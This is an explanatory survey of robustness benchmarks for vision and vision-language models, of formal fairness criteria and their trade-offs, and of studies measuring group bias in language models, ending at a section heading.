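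The models also didn't recognize objects the way people do. Their errors agreed only modestly with people's, scoring between 0.15 and 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At the highest strength, stickers hid about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models used what was left of the background. Part of the success may also come from training a model to fill in hidden parts of an image, as was done with EVA. This can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT v2, which was trained similarly, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

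### Models that answer questions about pictures

Answering questions about a picture is harder for vision-language models than naming the object in it. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters. It altered the images in 133 settings: 42 alterations at three strengths each, and seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down. Every setting used the same questions, with 869 from MMBench, mostly about what is visible, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which are at university level and have ten possible answers.

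The main results cover nine of the models. Most mild alterations lowered their MMBench scores by a point or less, but a few settings caused severe drops, with each model losing between 26 and 34 points at its worst setting. The most harmful alterations resampled the picture at a different resolution or stretched it like rubber. Resampling is a practical concern because ordinary software resizes images all the time.

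How bad an image looks to a person was a poor guide to how much it lowered the models' accuracy. Strong dimming lowered accuracy on MMBench by 1.6 points on average, while slight glass blur, which looks like a view through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1. Saxena and colleagues think this may be because most of these models cut an image into small patches, and glass blur scrambles the pattern inside each patch while dimming leaves it intact. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Strangely, the mildest glass blur lowered accuracy more than the stronger settings did, so part of the effect may come from how the software produces the blur.

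Turning the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, inverting the colours by 10.1, and mirroring the picture by 6.9. Some of these losses may not be failures, because the edits can change the right answer. Mirroring does this when a question asks which of two people is on the left, as does inverting the colours when a question asks about the colour of a car. A fair test would drop such questions or correct their answers.

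Bigger models weren't consistently more robust. The smallest and largest Qwen models each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of the settings. The smallest InternVL model did so in 9.8%.

### How much does the model gain from the image?

A model that ignores the picture can't lose anything when the picture gets worse. Saxena and colleagues therefore also asked every question with no image at all. They define visual gain as

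$$\text{VG}=\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}.$$

It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models got many of their right answers from the question and prior knowledge. Dividing the loss from an alteration by the visual gain shows how much of the picture's benefit has gone:

$$\text{relative corruption error}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{VG}}\times100\%.$$

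Google's Gemma 3 shows why this matters.

| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 85.3% | 33.0% |
| Worst alteration | 53.2% | 23.1% |
| No image | 41.2% | 22.2% |
| Loss in points | 32.1 | 9.9 |
| Share of visual gain lost | 73% | 92% |

On MMMU-Pro, the altered picture was almost useless to Gemma, though the drop in its score looks mild. A company that saw only the drop in points would probably trust Gemma more on the second test.

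Relative corruption error becomes unstable when a model gains little from the images. On MMMU-Pro, the smallest Qwen model gained only 7.1 points from them, about 38 questions out of 532. Its average relative corruption error was −6.8%, meaning that it scored higher on average with damaged images, probably because of chance differences on a few questions.

### Proprietary models

All the models in VLM-RobustBench have public weights, so its results may not hold for the products most people use. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that accept text, images and sound together. Six were proprietary Gemini models, from 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, and the other eight included Qwen, MiniCPM and Baichuan models. Each model answered 273 questions about short videos or images with sound, first with clean inputs and then with damaged ones.

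The Gemini models were more accurate on clean inputs (75–84%) than the other models (64–75%). Heavy image noise lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, an average of 11.6 points for the Gemini models and 11.3 for the others.

| Model | Clean | Heavy image noise | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 73.6% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4% | 62.8% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6% | 70.4% | 0.96 |
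| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 65.5% | 49.8% | 0.76 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the Qwen model by almost five points on clean inputs but was less accurate than Qwen under heavy noise. With only 273 questions, small differences between models could be due to chance, but noise lowered overall accuracy in both groups.

Blur and low resolution did little harm in this test, while noise was the most damaging change to the image. Saxena and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with noise often doing little harm and resampling causing some of the worst failures. The two tests used different models, questions and strengths of alteration, so a ranking of the most harmful alterations from one test may not hold in another.

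Kang and colleagues had people check the damaged pictures and sounds, and removed those that a person could no longer interpret. This is a good safeguard against blaming a model for missing information, but it also makes some results look too good. At the highest level of damage, the checkers rejected 83% of the pictures with covered areas, and the rest were probably the easiest. This is less of a problem for the noise results, because the checkers rejected few noisy pictures.

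When the picture was very noisy, all 14 models did worse with slightly damaged text than with badly damaged text, so the effects of damaging the two inputs didn't simply add up. This may be because the models keep relying on text that looks almost normal and use the picture only when the text is plainly broken, though Kang and colleagues say their results don't establish this. A developer who tests pictures and text separately would miss this problem.

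### Specialist images

A model may do badly on specialist images even when they are undamaged. Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP was weak at telling apart car models, flower species and types of aircraft, and that it did little better than random guessing when judging the distance to the nearest car. The version of CLIP that Zhu and colleagues tested correctly identified the aircraft type in 20.1% of images and the land type in 42.6% of satellite images.

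In scientific diagrams, a small mark can decide the answer. If blur hides one bond in a drawing of a molecule, the drawing may show a different molecule. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested vision-language models on chemistry and mathematics questions while gradually blurring, fading, rotating or cropping the images. They found that high accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict robustness to these changes.

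Rehman and Shafique also recorded how varied the model's answers were. A model that answers "B" to almost every question once the diagrams are blurred will still be right about a quarter of the time on four-option questions, and this accuracy makes it look as though it can still read some of the diagrams. They combine the loss of variety with the loss of accuracy, the change in calibration and the seriousness of the new errors, normally giving each equal weight.

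Cropping is a questionable test of robustness, though, because even a careful chemist would fail once the crop has removed the part of the diagram that contains the answer.

### The worst case within a small change

All these tests use alterations that somebody chose in advance. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst alteration anyone could choose, as long as it is very small. Let $x_i$ be an image with the right label $y_i$, and let $\delta$ be a change to its pixels, none of them by more than $\epsilon$. Worst-case accuracy is

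$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

A model is counted as correct on an image only if it gets the image right under every permitted change. A common bound on the change is $\epsilon=2/255$. Most image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as numbers from 0 to 255, so each value may change by at most 2, which a person would hardly notice.

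Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested a large version of CLIP in *Robustness in Both Domains*. It classified 76.4% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.0% under the worst small changes to those photographs. Two even larger versions also scored 0.0% under such changes. The robustness CLIP gained from varied web data therefore did not protect it against them.

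Robust training can help. One method, called FARE, fine-tunes the image encoder so that an altered picture gets nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. If $g_0$ is the original encoder and $g_\omega$ the new one, the training solves

$$\min_{\omega}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|g_0(x_i)-g_\omega(x_i+\delta_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

The inner part finds the change that moves the embedding furthest, and the outer part adjusts the encoder to reduce that movement. Because the embeddings stay close to the old ones, other systems built on CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining.

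The first row below is from Abad Rocamora and colleagues. The others are from Zhu and colleagues, who tested a less accurate version of CLIP, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the rest.

| Test images | Clean accuracy, before → after | Worst-case accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.4% → 74.7% | 0.0% → 47.6% |
| Everyday objects | 85.7% → 81.0% | 14.7% → 50.7% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 87.4% → 79.4% | 1.0% → 31.1% |
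| Flowers | 65.5% → 48.0% | 1.1% → 17.1% |
| Food | 83.9% → 55.3% | 0.7% → 11.7% |
| Car models | 52.0% → 38.7% | 0.0% → 6.8% |

Robust training seems worthwhile on ImageNet, where it lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points and raises worst-case accuracy by almost 48. On food images, worst-case accuracy rises by only 11 points, while ordinary accuracy drops by almost 29. Ordinary accuracy on satellite images also fell, from 42.6% to 21.9%. Whether to use robust training therefore depends on the type of image and the likelihood of an attack. For example, a phone app that identifies dishes would probably work better without it.

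The "worst case" in such tables is only the worst that the researchers found, and a stronger search could lower the figure. This is a particular concern for defences that leave the model unchanged and correct each image's embedding when the model is used. Zhu and colleagues propose one that reaches 50.0% worst-case accuracy on ImageNet with no loss on clean images, but they also note that earlier defences of this general kind often failed once an attacker took them into account.

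Training a model to be robust to altered images doesn't protect it against altered text either. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also used CLIP to sort news stories by topic. Changing one character in each story lowered the large version's accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7% in the worst case, and using a robust image encoder made almost no difference. Training the text encoder in a similar way raised worst-case accuracy to about 60%.

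## What would it mean for a general-purpose model to be fair?

Most formal definitions of fairness come from research on models that do one job, such as predicting which borrowers will repay a loan. Even then, the definitions often conflict. They also require information that nobody has for all the uses of a chatbot that writes stories, answers medical questions and sorts job applications.

### Three ways to compare groups

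Let $A$ be a person's group, $Y$ the true outcome (1 if the person is qualified for a job) and $\hat{Y}$ the model's decision (1 if it selects the person).

| Criterion | Formula | What must be equal between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1)$ | The share of people selected |
| Equalized odds | $P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1,Y=y)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | The share of qualified people selected, and the share of unqualified people selected |
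| Predictive parity | $P(Y=1\mid \hat{Y}=1,A=0)=P(Y=1\mid \hat{Y}=1,A=1)$ | The share of selected people who are qualified |

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds, which lets a decision depend on the group only through the true outcome. A model that always predicts the true outcome therefore satisfies it.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the rest.

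| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
| Total selected | 45 | 31 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 77% |

Equalized odds holds, but demographic parity and predictive parity both fail. The selection ratio is 31/45, or 0.69. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Here the difference is just significant ($z=2.04$, against a cutoff of 1.96). According to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) approved a final rule in December 2026 rescinding its decades-old guidelines on adverse impact, which include the four-fifths rule.

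An employer could satisfy either of the other criteria by changing only how many unqualified people it selects from group 2.

| Criterion satisfied | Unqualified people selected from group 2 | Share of group 2's selected who are qualified | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 7 of 70 (10%) | 77% | 0.69 |
| Predictive parity | 3 of 70 (4%) | 89% | 0.60 |
| Demographic parity | 21 of 70 (30%) | 53% | 1.00 |

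Predictive parity moves the selection ratio further below four fifths. Demographic parity gives unqualified people in group 2 three times the chance of being selected as unqualified people in group 1.

### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict comes from the difference in base rates, meaning that 50% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with one equation. If $p$ is a group's base rate, FPR the share of unqualified people selected, FNR the share of qualified people rejected, and PPV the share of selected people who are qualified, then

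$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The first fraction is 1 for group 1 and 0.43 for group 2. So if PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, FPR has to differ, unless the model never selects an unqualified person, in which case FPR is zero in both.

Chouldechova studied a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant much the same chance of reoffending in either group, a property called predictive parity. Both findings were correct, and because the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool with predictive parity could not also have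 had equal error rates.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. It considers three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and so do unqualified people. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

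To see why, let $s_1$ be the average score of qualified people and $s_0$ that of unqualified people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $p=p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0$, which rearranges to

$$p\,(1-s_1)=(1-p)\,s_0.$$

For group 1 this gives $1-s_1=s_0$, and for group 2 it gives $0.3(1-s_1)=0.7s_0$. Both hold only if $s_0=0$ and $s_1=1$, which is perfect prediction.

The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software. Under an approximate version of the theorem, a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The severity of the conflict in practice therefore depends on how much the groups' base rates differ.

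### Asking what would have happened

All the criteria except demographic parity take the recorded outcome as the truth. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will record more arrests there even if people everywhere break the law equally often. A model that predicts arrests can then satisfy equalized odds and still be unfair.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a causal definition instead. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

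$$P(\hat{Y}_{A=a'}=1\mid A=a,X=x)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=a,X=x).$$

Here $X$ is the information the model receives about the person, and $\hat{Y}_{A=a'}$ is the decision it would make if the person belonged to group $a'$ instead of $a$. To apply the definition, a researcher first uses the person's record to infer background factors that the group does not affect. The researcher then changes the group in a causal model and works out what else would have changed and what the decision would have been.

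Their example is an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them, even if it doesn't use race in setting prices. In a simple linear version, giving the insurer's model each driver's race removes the unfairness, because the model can then correct for the part of the preference for red cars that comes from race.

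Testing for counterfactual fairness takes more than swapping the name on a job application, which leaves the applicant's schools and past jobs unchanged. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone also has to decide which alternative world to compare with. In the hiring example, the counts alone can't show whether the model is counterfactually fair. If only 30 people in group 2 are qualified because discrimination gave the group worse schooling, selecting people for their qualifications fails the test.

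Kusner and colleagues propose basing decisions on factors that group membership doesn't affect, and they argue that the conflict between the other criteria no longer matters if this is done. This approach may suit a scholarship better than a surgical post, where the hospital needs someone who can already operate. They do mention variants that accept some effects of group membership as legitimate.

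### How an average can hide unfairness

Whether decisions count as fair also depends on which ones a researcher pools. Suppose a company has two jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants. For the warehouse job it selects 80 Black and 60 white applicants, and for the finance job 30 Black and 50 white applicants. Overall it selects 110 people from each group, which satisfies demographic parity exactly, but in finance it selects Black applicants at only 0.6 times the rate of white applicants.

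*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found such hidden disparities in real hiring data. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all by having applicants play short online games. For each client, it trained a classifier to tell the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. These classifiers were not large pretrained models.

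Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of all applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when each position was examined separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants, respectively. If pymetrics had recommended these applications at the rate of the most-selected group, it would have recommended about 11,500 more from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants.

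These figures correct for the number of positions tested, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. They exclude the people who didn't report their race, about 60% of the total. The researchers had no measure of who would have done the job well, so they could test selection rates but not equalized odds or predictive parity. Adverse impact doesn't by itself prove that an employer broke the law.

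Comparing groups also can't show whether the same individuals are rejected every time. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If each application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 0.02%. Some of these applicants may have suited none of the jobs. But Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, which did not share a single screening system. Employers who all rely on one pretrained model might also reject the same people more often than chance predicts, though this study can't show whether they do.

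### Decisions and descriptions

Denying someone a job or a loan is a harm of allocation. A model can also cause a harm of representation by stereotyping a group, demeaning it or leaving it out, even when it makes no decision about anyone. The three group criteria suit harms of allocation much better than harms of representation, because they compare decisions about real people.

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty of defining fair representation. They asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. An invented person has no true gender, so no single answer is an error, and whether the share of women is too high depends on the comparison. Women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of the population, and an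 equal split between categories would make them 50% of the characters.

Zheng and colleagues argue for using the population figure when a user just asks for a character from a particular country, and the workforce figure when the aim is to simulate the workforce. They present this as a choice that researchers must defend, because the data alone don't determine which figure to use.

### When a model has no fixed task

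To use the group formulas, a researcher has to know the decision, the group, the population and usually the correct outcome. Most of these are known for a hiring model but not for a general-purpose model. For example, a recommendation letter has no single correct version to serve as $Y$. The model's users may change from month to month, and nobody outside the developer knows who they are. A user's group may appear only indirectly, through a dialect, a name or a remark about a mosque.

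In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) conclude that a general-purpose large language model (LLM) can't be fair in general, even by one serious criterion. They give four reasons.

**The model can't be unaware of groups.** A lender can delete the gender column from a spreadsheet, but ordinary text contains many clues to group membership. If a story says that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, removing her origin removes the reason the trip was easy. Language models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. This premise is convincing, but it is a weak objection to the possibility of a fair model, since the red-car example shows that ignoring group membership doesn't guarantee fairness.

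**Fairness to the people who produce content may stop making sense.** A search engine can share exposure fairly among San Francisco's coffee shops. But if a chatbot explains how to roast coffee without sending anyone to the websites it learned from, the sites get equal exposure only because they all get none, so equal exposure is the wrong measure here. A measure of credit or payment might still work, and Anthis and colleagues themselves suggest treating the developer as another party with its own interests.

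**No model can be fair in every context.** Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across every possible population. Different uses also conflict, because a lender may need to ignore gender while a doctor may need to consider it. Removing information about every sensitive characteristic would leave the model of little use.

The argument depends mostly on this premise, and there are two good replies to it. The first is to narrow the task. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) uses multiple-choice prompts to turn a closed language model into a classifier, then uses labelled examples to adjust its predictions until they meet a chosen group criterion. The second is to adapt the definition of fairness to open-ended answers. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares the claims in a model's answers and tests whether they vary more between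 groups than within them. Neither approach makes a model fair in every use, but most users need fairness only in particular uses. A model could also retain information about gender but not use it when assessing a loan application, if it can identify the task from the prompt. Experiments are needed to test whether models do this reliably.

A system built from fair components can still be unfair. Suppose two screening tools each pass 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, and applicants must pass both tools. If the tools pass the same 50 people in group 1 but have only 25 in common in group 2, the combined selection ratio is 25/50, or 0.5. Products that join a chatbot to an image generator can have similar problems, so the whole product needs testing as well as its parts.

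This argument is not a theorem, unlike the results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues. Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new definitions might avoid the difficulties. Their argument is a strong reason to distrust a certificate that calls a model "fair" without naming a use, but a weak reason to give up on fairness in a specific use. They too recommend testing models in context.

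### When groups should be treated differently

Many fairness tests count any difference between groups as bias. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that a model that ignored all group differences could pass 32 of 37 existing fairness benchmarks for language models. They argue that ignoring these differences is sometimes a mistake. For example, the US military draft has applied only to men, and a shop that bans headwear may refuse a baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab.

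They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Let $C$ be the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out a group, $N$ the number on which it should have, and $W$ the number on which it picks out a group but should have treated both alike. The two scores are

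$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{C}{N},\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{C}{C+W}.$$

Both scores are necessary because a model can rarely draw an unjustified distinction between groups and still miss most of the justified ones. For example, a model that correctly picks out a group on 300 of 1,000 questions where a distinction is justified, and wrongly does so on 20 of 1,000 where it is not, has a CtxtAware score of 0.94 but a DiffAware score of only 0.30.

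Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models scored better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Telling a model to avoid bias usually lowered its DiffAware score and could make it withdraw a correct statement that women were overrepresented in an occupation.

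Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) that models can recognise these differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether group membership should matter before answering. Of the five prompting methods tested, this one gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But a model can also raise its DiffAware score by drawing distinctions everywhere, so that score alone can't show that the models' judgement improved. Wang, Phan and colleagues had found that prompts encouraging more distinctions raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

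People also disagree about the right answers. Four of the eight question sets concern facts, such as what the law allows, and the other four depend on values. In one of these four, "yes" is scored as the correct answer to whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black Americans as university teachers, because they are underrepresented in that job. Someone who opposes affirmative action would call that answer unfair. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that people may reject the values in these sets, and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose rather than average all eight.

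## Do language models treat people differently by group?

In many tests they do, but the size of the difference and which group benefits depend heavily on the test. Researchers use three main kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Example | Sign of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | A short story about an old man and a young man, then a question about which of them struggles with phones | The model picks the old man, though the story gives no clue |
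| Counterfactual test | The same résumé under two names, or the same remark in two dialects | The model's judgement changes |
| Open-ended writing | A request for a story about a nurse | Some groups keep getting the same traits or roles |

### Question sets

The best-known question set is *BBQ*, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2022). It has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about age, race, gender, religion and other characteristics. In one item, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Another version adds a sentence showing which of the two was struggling, and the model should then name him, even if he is the grandson. Without this version, a model could get full marks by never naming anyone.

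For the versions with a clear answer, let $n_s$ be the number of answers that fit the stereotype and $n_a$ the number that go against it. The bias score is

$$s=2\cdot\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_a}-1.$$

The score $s$ runs from −1 to 1. The stereotyped answer is correct in half of these questions, so a model that makes no mistakes scores 0. For the ambiguous versions, the researchers calculate $s$ from the answers that name someone and multiply it by the error rate, $1-\text{accuracy}$.

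Suppose a model correctly says "not enough information" on 900 of 1,000 ambiguous questions. On the other 100 it picks the stereotyped person 80 times and the other person 20 times. Then $s=0.6$, and the final score is $0.1\times0.6=0.06$. At 99% accuracy, the score can't exceed 0.01 even if every error fits a stereotype, so strong models end up with nearly identical bias scores.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) call the well-known bias tests saturated, meaning that recent models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Some developers still use BBQ. Anthropic includes it in the June 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 5 and describes the model's bias results as similar to those of earlier models. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 lists a different bias test, "first-person fairness", which measures whether a chatbot's answers change with the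 user's name. BBQ can still be used to detect that a new model has become worse, but it is no longer much use for choosing between good models.

### Passing direct tests and failing indirect ones

A chatbot will usually reject a racist statement if a user asks about it directly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 for racial bias without mentioning race. They gave the models remarks in African American English and Standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and measured which adjectives each model associated with the speaker.

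When a prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, the newer models produced mostly positive adjectives. When dialect was the only clue to the speaker's race, they produced much more negative ones, such as "lazy" and "stupid". Training on human feedback seemed to reduce the open stereotypes but not the hidden ones.

The researchers also had models judge imaginary defendants from a single remark. The models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of Standard American English. When choosing between life in prison and death for murder, they sentenced 27.7% of the African American English speakers to death, compared with 22.8% of the Standard American English speakers. The models had little except the dialect to go on, so the gap might be smaller with a real case file. They are also several generations old. Still, the test revealed differences that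 HELM's dialect test could not, because HELM doesn't measure what a model infers about the writer.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a test from psychology, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people link two ideas. In their version, the model receives two names, such as Paul and Anna, and a list of words, and writes one of the names beside each word. Suppose half the words concern science and half concern the arts. The score is

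$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{science words given to Paul}}{\text{all words given to Paul}}+\frac{\text{arts words given to Anna}}{\text{all words given to Anna}}-1.$$

If eight of Paul's ten words are about science and eight of Anna's ten are about the arts, the bias is $0.8+0.8-1=0.6$. Random choices would give an average bias of 0.

Bai and colleagues used a word-association test to check eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found stereotyped associations in all four categories. A model might reproduce a stereotype in word associations without acting on it, so they also asked each model to choose between two people, for example to lead a science workshop. The word-association scores predicted these choices better than an older method that measures distances between words inside a model.

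Asking a model to choose between two people can exaggerate its preference, however. A model that would rate two candidates 7.1 and 7.0 out of 10 may pick the first every time, which would look like total exclusion of the second. This matters if an employer uses the model to choose between finalists, but much less if the employer interviews everyone who scores above 6.

### Stories and other free writing

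Question sets and word games can only find the stereotypes that their designers thought to include. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu extract links between identities and descriptions from whatever the model writes, so unexpected links can appear. Searching this widely will also pick up some accidental links. If a researcher uses the usual 5% significance threshold to check 1,000 links that don't exist, about 50 will look real without a correction for the number of checks.

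Le Jeune and colleagues at the AI-testing company Giskard collected more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. The harmful stereotypes they found were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region, so a developer who tests only in English would miss many of them. The stereotypes in each language tended to concern groups that face prejudice where people speak it.

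Le Jeune and Rivera Campos (2026), in *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation*, emphasise that all 23 models produced harmful stereotypes, including many that the same models labelled as harmful when asked. This is good evidence that recognising a stereotype doesn't stop a model from writing one. The finding that every model did so is less informative, because the models wrote about 28,000 stories each on average, and a model could count as a failure even if nearly all its stories were fine. How often the stereotypes appear is more useful for comparing models.

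Free writing doesn't always follow the traditional stereotype either. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, most of the invented American chief executives were women.

### Experiments with résumés

The standard way to study discrimination in hiring is to send employers invented résumés with names that suggest different groups. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 of these to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. Researchers can now run the same experiment on a language model in an afternoon, but the result depends on what else they put in the prompt.

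Karvonen and Marks (2025) show this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Earlier experiments had used prompts with little more than a résumé and a job, and a simple instruction to avoid bias seemed to remove any difference between groups. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models.

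With these details, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, even when the prompt included a warning against bias. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Bertrand and Mullainathan found bias in the opposite direction among employers, as did Hofmann and colleagues with dialect.

The instruction to be selective may help explain why the gaps appeared. A slight preference for one group can't change many decisions when a model recommends nearly everyone for an interview, but when it can accept only a few, many candidates will be close to the cut-off and a slight preference can decide between them. A short prompt with a generous standard could therefore hide an existing preference. Selectivity doesn't explain the direction of the gaps. Developers may have trained models to avoid the familiar kind of discrimination and overcorrected, though the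 experiment doesn't test this.

The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. Removing names didn't fully eliminate it, because the models could infer a candidate's race from details such as their college. But when Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activations to remove the signals linked to race and gender, the gaps fell below 2.5% in every case. This is strong evidence that those signals had caused most of the difference.

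*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), by two researchers at a Japanese company that makes hiring technology, counts any departure from judging on merit as bias, whichever group it favours. It calls one pattern "prosocial overcorrection". Employers need this kind of test because one that looks only for harm to women and minorities would miss a model that rejected men because they were men.

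*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) uses 18 models to compare anonymised résumés that contain subtle cultural markers with neutral versions for the same job. It treats a 50% win rate against the neutral version as fair. But the markers add material to the résumé, and a model may prefer a fuller résumé. If every group won 60% of the time, the markers would have affected the outcome without favouring any group over another. Comparing the groups' win rates with each other avoids this problem.

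### When every employer has the same bias

Before employers used language models, discrimination varied a lot between firms, so applicants whom one firm treated unfairly might do better at another. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examines what could happen if employers all switch to similar models. It used multiple-choice hiring prompts to compare the callback rates that models from ten providers gave to different demographic groups, and found that the models' biases were correlated.

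The direction of each bias matters as much as its size. A hypothetical example with two employers illustrates this, assuming that each decides independently once it knows an applicant's group.

| | Group A rejected by both | Group B rejected by both |
|---|---|---|
| One rejects 60% of A and 40% of B, the other 40% of A and 60% of B | 24% | 24% |
| Both reject 60% of A and 40% of B | 36% | 16% |

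Each employer is equally biased in both rows. But when their biases favor the same group, members of group A are more than twice as likely as members of group B to be rejected by every employer. In *Monocultural Biases*, the rate of systemic exclusion, which usually means rejection by every system, ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

These rates come from a simulation and depend on how selective the imaginary employers are. Real employers use different instructions and have people review some decisions. The study supports Bommasani and colleagues' worry about a shared screening system, and it also suggests that buying from different providers may offer less protection than employers expect.

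### Separating bias from random variation

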